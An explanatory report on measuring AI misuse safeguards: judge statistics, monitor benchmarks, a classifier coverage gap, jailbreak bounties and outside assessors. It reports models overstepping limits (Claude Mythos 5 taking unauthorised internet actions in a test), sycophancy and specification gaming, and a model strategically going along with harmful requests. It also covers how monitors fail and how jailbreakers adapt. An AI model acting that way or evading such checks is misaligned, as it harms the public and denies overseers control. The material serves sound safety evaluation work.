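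Both calculations can go wrong if the company measures the judge on one model's outputs and then uses it on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors grow as R − F shrinks. In one test, a judge that had to recognise correct answers to biology questions had an R − F of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A company should therefore measure its judge again when it releases a new model. A change in the amount of harm alone does not matter, because the Rogan-Gladen formula remains valid as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows.

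### Adding a few human labels to many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference does not require separate estimates of the judge's recall and false positive rate. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small random one, and the difference between human and machine labels on the small sample corrects the result. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026):

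estimate = λ × M + (H − λ × m)

M is the share of the large sample that the judge flags, m is the share of the small sample that it flags, and H is the share of the small sample that people find harmful. λ controls how much weight the machine labels get.

Suppose the judge flags 1.2% of 100,000 exchanges. People label another 1,000 and find 12 harmful. The judge flags 15 of these 1,000, including ten of the harmful ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is

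1.2% + (1.2% − 1.5%) = 0.9%

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 1.2%. But the small sample happened to contain more flagged exchanges than usual, so it probably contained more harm than usual too. Correcting for this lowers the standard error from 0.34 to 0.27 percentage points, as much as about 660 extra human labels would.

A better choice of λ would save more. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by roughly the share of the variation in human labels that the predictions explain. In this example, that share is about 55%. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 human labels.

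The estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is, as long as both samples are drawn at random from the same traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can become biased otherwise, for instance if the human-labeled outputs come from last year's traffic.

Rare harm is a more serious problem. If the true rate is 15 in a million, 1,000 human labels will almost never include a harmful exchange, so they cannot show what the judge misses. When a sample does include one and the judge misses it, that adds 1,000 cases per million to the estimate. The method is still right on average, but nearly every estimate is too low and a few are far too high. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found a similar weakness in a related method, whose confidence intervals failed to contain the true value far too often when events were rare and labels were limited.

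Both corrections assume that the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if reviewers make mistakes, the judge's measured error rates show how often it disagrees with the reviewers, not how often it is wrong. Self-assessment's 78% catch rate has the same limitation because it was measured against a classifier's labels.

### How reliable language models are as monitors

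Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of responses. Each pair contained one response with misbehaviour and one without. There were three kinds of misbehaviour:

- breaches of safety rules or permissions, such as insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, in which a hint led a model to abandon an answer it had previously got right
- specification gaming, in which a model exploited a loophole instead of doing the task

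Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Exact figures were published for four of the monitors, which were asked for either a plain verdict or a verdict supported by quotations.

| Monitor | Missed, plain verdict | False alarms, plain verdict | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
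| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

For three of the monitors, changing the prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other, which Yang and colleagues conclude is its main effect. Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to quote evidence. Miss rates also differed widely between kinds of misbehaviour, which the overall rates don't show. When asked for a plain verdict, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety and permission violations and 33% of the sycophancy, while GPT-4o-mini missed 49% and 29% respectively.

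The false alarm rates would be unusable on real traffic, where 36% would mean 360,000 false flags per million exchanges. But the benchmark's harmless responses are much harder to clear than ordinary traffic, because they answer the same tasks as the harmful ones, and many of those tasks invite misbehaviour. Some labels are also doubtful, because for general safety questions the researchers relied on which of two answers people had preferred, and the less popular answer is not always harmful. The benchmark also focused on inexpensive models, and the four in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to monitors based on the strongest models of late 2026.

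The training experiment is probably more relevant to companies that build small classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect unsafe code, which cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to 0%, but the trained model missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on all the available data lowered false alarms overall but raised the miss rate for unfamiliar gaming from 49% to 70%. Anthropic's self-assessment, which relies on a much larger model, was far less affected by gaps in its training examples.

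*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a later field study, shows that a quality gate can pass every defect even when its language model judge notices many of them. The study examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. People who read 100 of its test conversations confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate had passed all 100 conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. No statistical correction can recover the defect rate from a gate that flags nothing, because its measured recall and false positive rate are both zero and the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes 0 ÷ 0.

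### Why recall on known attacks is not recall on real traffic

A company can easily measure recall on a test set because it already knows which cases are harmful. But somebody had to notice, write or collect those cases, so the set contains few attacks of kinds that nobody has recognised.

In the retraining example, recall fell from 77% to 50% as a new disguise spread, but a test set with the old mix of attacks would still show 77%. The company could reweight the test results if it knew the real mix, but it would have to find the missed attacks to learn it.

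Holding back part of the data for testing does not solve this if all of it comes from the same sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts, including a simple classifier that uses a model's activations. The classifier's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.997 on held-out examples from datasets used in training and 0.912 on datasets excluded from training. It therefore ranked such pairs wrongly about 0.3% of the time on familiar datasets and 8.8% of the time on new ones, nearly 30 times as often.

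A deliberately difficult test set, like the one for OpenAI's biology monitor, can also cause the opposite error, an overestimate of how much harmful output goes undetected. Red-teaming measures how well a system withstands the people attacking it, not the share of misuse it catches.

A test set also gives every example equal weight, whereas in real traffic one user may account for most of the harm. Suppose one customer sends 100,000 harmful requests and the company catches them all, while 100 other people send one each and it catches half. Its recall is 99.95% if it counts requests and about 50% if it counts people. The number of requests matters a great deal for child abuse material sent in bulk, but the 50% figure is more important for weapons, where one answer may be enough.

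## Testing each stage of a running system

An estimate of a classifier's recall is valid only if the classifier ran on the traffic. One set of Anthropic's classifiers did not run on part of the traffic for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and The Next Web describes it in detail.

### Eleven months without a classifier

Anthropic first released models guarded by classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations.

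The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that was also active on the contractors' traffic. It turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so harmful exchanges went through and no record of them reached a reviewer.

No alarm sounded because the alarms and the reviewers both depended on flags. But the absence of flags was itself evidence of a fault. At 0.05%, the rate at which Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 flags, or 200 a day. Even at a hundredth of that rate, a working system would go a week without a flag only about once in a million weeks. A separate count of flags for these platforms would have exposed the fault within days, but in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic had not considered that misuse could happen there.

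The company still had the conversations, so it ran Claude Sonnet 5 on everything the users had written, with instructions to flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | No count reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All |
| Total | 1,197 | |

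Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The company expects that serious help with a biological weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations, according to ai.rud.is.

The evidence is weakest for the red-teamers. Anthropic wrote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Dangerous questions are part of that job, so an attacker's questions would not have stood out. A reading of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts found nothing, but at 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be harmful. The scan also covered only the human side of each conversation, so it could have missed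 requests that look harmless without the answer.

Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it now considers other undiscovered gaps of this kind more likely. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi concludes that if people claim to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them without having to defeat them.

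Even an accurate classifier can't catch harmful traffic it never receives. If 4% of traffic bypasses a classifier with 95% recall, and harmful traffic is spread evenly, overall recall falls only to about 91%. Once attackers learn of the gap, they will send more of their harmful traffic through it, and overall recall will fall further.

A filter for training data failed in a similar way. Anthropic wanted to exclude published conversations in which a Claude model strategically went along with harmful requests, because new models might learn to do the same. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay about the August report, wrong settings let such material into the training data for several generations of models. Staff noticed only when they investigated odd behaviour in a new model.

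### A test for each stage

| Stage | Fault that could go unnoticed | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to traffic | Some traffic bypasses the classifier | Compare exchanges served with exchanges scored, for each route |
| Classifier and response | The classifier runs, but the system does not block or log | Send known harmful cases through the live system |
| Threshold | A change overwhelms reviewers or blocks ordinary users | Run the new threshold in shadow deployment |
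| Filters before human review | The filters discard real harm along with false alarms | Insert staged cases among the day's flags |
| Human review | Reviewers miss harm or apply the rules differently | Seed the queue with known cases and have two people review a sample |
| Escalation | Nobody with the authority to act does so in time | Hold drills |
| Retraining | The new version misses attacks that the old one caught | Run both versions on the same cases |

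Coverage has to be counted separately for each route that traffic takes to the model. The contractors' 133 million exchanges come to about 400,000 a day, which would be about 4% of the traffic on a service handling 10 million exchanges a day.

| Route | Served | Scored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 6,000,000 | 5,999,000 | 99.98% |
| Business customers | 3,600,000 | 3,599,000 | 99.97% |
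| Contractors | 400,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,598,000 | 96% |

An alarm for total coverage below 95% would not have sounded. The number of requests served also has to come from an independent source, such as the servers that run the model, because the classifier has no record of traffic that never reached it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends that a separate service record each request, and the settings in force, before the request goes through. Automated checks can then look for requests without a matching result. Switches that disable blocking should not affect these records.

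A monitor can check everything in its sample and still leave most activity unchecked. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic that its offline monitor sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, there is only an 18% chance that the monitor checks any action in a run of 100.

Coverage counts show that the classifier produced a score, but not that the system acted on it. To test whether it does, a company can send known harmful requests through the live system from ordinary accounts. It should confirm that the system blocks each request, logs the flag and puts the case in the review queue. With the setting used on the contractors' platforms, the system would have failed all three checks.

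These tests need repeating, because a fault may affect only some servers. If one server in ten has lost its classifier, a single test has a 10% chance of finding the fault, but 24 hourly tests have a 92% chance. A company can also switch off the classifier for a test account to see whether an alarm sounds.

Anthropic already sends identical test prompts to each platform that offers its models, but that helps only if the list of platforms is complete. Compiling the list from traffic records is safer than relying on staff memory, since the February risk report left out the contractors. Passing such a test is weak evidence of good recall, because the classifier may have trained on similar prompts. A failure is much more informative, and the essay recommends treating the whole layer as compromised if even one test case gets through.

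### Changing a threshold or a classifier

A company cannot use old logs to predict the effect of lowering its first-stage threshold, because the second stage never scored the exchanges that the first stage cleared. In a shadow deployment, the company gets the missing scores by running the new threshold on live traffic for a week while the old one stays in control. People read a sample of the exchanges on which the two thresholds disagree.

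Shadow results only approximate live results, because a conversation that the live system would have stopped continues and may produce ten flags instead of one. Users also never see the refusals that might have led them to reword a harmless request or disguise a harmful one. A limited release, perhaps to 1% of users, can then test how people respond.

After retraining, the company has to test the whole cascade as well as the new classifier. In Anthropic's system, the probe's score makes up 55% of the final score. If a retrained probe gave every exchange a raw score one point higher, the final score of every escalated exchange would rise by 0.55, and some verdicts would change even though the second stage was the same. The company can see which verdicts changed by running the old version in shadow alongside the new one.

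### Testing filters, reviewers and escalation

The filters between a monitor and its human reviewers need to be tested separately, because a true case they discard goes unreviewed, just as if the monitor had missed it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August results showed that the later filters of its offline monitoring cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests they also removed most of the true positives. In those tests, the monitor's catch rate alone would have greatly overstated how many true cases reached a researcher.

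Seeded cases test reviewers in the same way. A manager adds cases with known answers to the queue and makes them look like ordinary ones. Three a day take up about 4% of a reviewer's time and give 60 results in 20 working days. A reviewer who gets 54 right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but the true figure could be from 80% to 95%. Sixty results are therefore enough to identify a struggling reviewer, but not to rank good ones.

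Double review, in which two people judge the same case independently, shows whether reviewers understand the rules in the same way. Raw agreement is misleading when most flags are false alarms. If two reviewers each dismissed five cases in six at random, they would still agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

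If the reviewers agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 72% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa cannot reveal a mistake that both reviewers make, but seeded cases can if the person who wrote the answers did not make the same mistake.

An escalation drill sends a staged case to the people who would have to act on a real one, including at night and at weekends. The company measures how long the case takes to reach somebody with the authority to stop the activity, and whether that person does so. The staged case should be ambiguous, because people received the important facts before the Hugging Face intrusion and the Tumbler Ridge attack but misjudged them. A drill with an obvious emergency would not have exposed that weakness.

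Drills also leave out the time before anyone notices a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes, but The Next Web reports that the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, the access included Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. A drill that begins with the tip tests only the 90-minute response.

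### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Known test cases show whether a system still stops familiar attacks. To find new ones, companies hire red-teamers or run bug bounties.

People look for the flaws that a bounty rewards. In May 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for strategies that worked on more questions and produced better answers, because it expected a person without expertise to need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months. A trick that extracted one answer earned little, although that answer could greatly help an attacker who already knew the rest.

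The company estimated that a skilled red-teamer might need 50 hours, so the top reward would pay $520 an hour. Someone who saw only a one in ten chance of winning it would expect $52 an hour, ignoring smaller rewards. If too few skilled people take part, a bounty may find nothing even though the system is weak.

Testers also need to define success. In an earlier public contest, Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A grader awarded points for specific details, and each question had a passing score. The passing scores averaged 4.4 points. Successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so some could probably have obtained more, and the gap of about a third probably overstates how much useful detail jailbreaks remove.

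A test must let attackers adapt, because real attackers do. Participants in this contest saw their scores and tried again. On the sixth question, everyone who succeeded needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A test that allowed one attempt per question would have recorded those attacks as failures. Testing with a collection of old attacks also overestimates protection, because those attacks don't adapt to the system being tested.

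With enough time, someone will probably break any such system, so whether anyone succeeded depends heavily on how long people tried. Developers report the time to the first success as a rough measure of how much effort an attack takes. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. The fastest needed an estimated 33 hours, and the mean was 50.

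That mean excludes everyone who failed. Suppose 100 people spend a total of 4,000 hours on a system and four succeed after 50 hours each. The group spent 1,000 hours per success, which is the better estimate for a typical participant. The 50-hour mean is a better estimate of how long a skilled attacker needs, and it matters more if that attacker can publish the jailbreak for others to use.

Total hours are also informative when nobody succeeds. Contest participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Constitutional Classifiers++ without a complete success. If successes occur at a constant rate, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that people of similar skill would need more than about 580 hours per success on average.

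The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller than the ones participants attacked in its contest, and were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. The deployed system could therefore have been easier to break.

A bounty can also test offline monitoring. Everyone in the programme is trying to get past the safeguards, so the company knows how many attackers there are and can measure the share its monitors identify (their recall). Anthropic planned to use its bounty this way. The measured recall applies only to people who attack like bounty participants.

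Anthropic has said it wants its internal red team to be better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A bounty that finds no jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of safety if the institute has not yet tested the same version.

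### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A count of jailbreaks does not distinguish trivial ones from catastrophic ones. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in mid-2026, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Four scores determine a jailbreak's level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

| Score | What it measures | What makes it high |
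|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack the technique works on | The same technique works almost everywhere |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with AI |
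| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | The technique is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0. Otherwise, the evaluator adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which later judgement can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a fault that will take a long time to fix and a single output so dangerous that it alone requires a response.

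This one-way adjustment compensates for a weakness of adding the scores. A narrow, secret jailbreak that gives experts extraordinary help can have the same total as a public one that gives slight help with many tasks. The evaluator can separate the two by rating the first higher, but not by rating the second lower.

A jailbreak's severity rating depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating can also rise if a jailbreak technique leaks, because discoverability is zero while a trusted researcher keeps the technique confidential.

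By this standard, the finding that led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June would probably be CJS-0, since every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result. Still, it is reasonable to measure a jailbreak against what attackers can already do. Settling who decides what they can already do is harder, and Anthropic is asking governments and other companies to help develop the scale.

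### What outside assessors can see and publish

A company that designs its own tests can overlook the same things in the tests as in the system. In its 2025 guidance, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion. This makes it easier for outsiders to spot gaps and object to a particular step. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report has a similar structure, but its argument covered only the threats the company had thought of. The contractors' platforms were unguarded starting that same month.

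The institute also tests models itself, which carries risks. On August 4, 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of these tests. According to Anthropic, the model was deliberately given internet access and was running without cybersecurity safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that in ten of 122 runs of one exercise, models acted against real targets. Outside testers who switch off a model's safeguards therefore need live monitoring as much as the developer does.

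Since October 2026, Anthropic has placed outside assessors inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for staff of METR, the evaluator whose employee had earlier attacked Anthropic's offline monitor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have this access, along with company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them.

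METR publishes its own findings. According to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

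METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redactions can matter. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is broader than the terms it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

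METR can also disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from models in use by July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both publications concern AI's contribution to AI research, so neither shows whether the output classifiers work.

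Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that the quality of an assessment depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as on access.

OpenAI announced a similar programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed part of the company's work and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. An agreed scope makes an assessment manageable, but it could easily exclude a gap like the one on the contractors' platforms.

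Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire auditors by December 31. The audits will be more useful if auditors can trace live traffic through the system than if they can only read the company's description of it.

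Anthropic has also tried an internal reviewer, giving a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it whether a draft chapter of the August report was misleading. The Next Web reports that after 24 minutes, Claude called the chapter largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete removal of one incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. But Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it is not an independent assessor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review but had not done so.

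### When the safeguards are not ready

Tests and assessments protect people only if a bad result changes what a company does. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also restricted internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

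The release pause had begun before the announcement. It is separate from the delay in training a new model, which Amodei revealed in the same essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

In June, Anthropic had made the opposite choice with Fable 5, releasing it without waiting for a more precise biology classifier. A company can release a model with too many false alarms and reduce them later, although this inconveniences users in the meantime. Too many misses are a much stronger reason to wait. In his explanation, Amodei did not specify which kind of error was too frequent in November, or what result would allow releases to resume.

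Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifiers improved enough or Anthropic lowered its requirements under commercial pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause.
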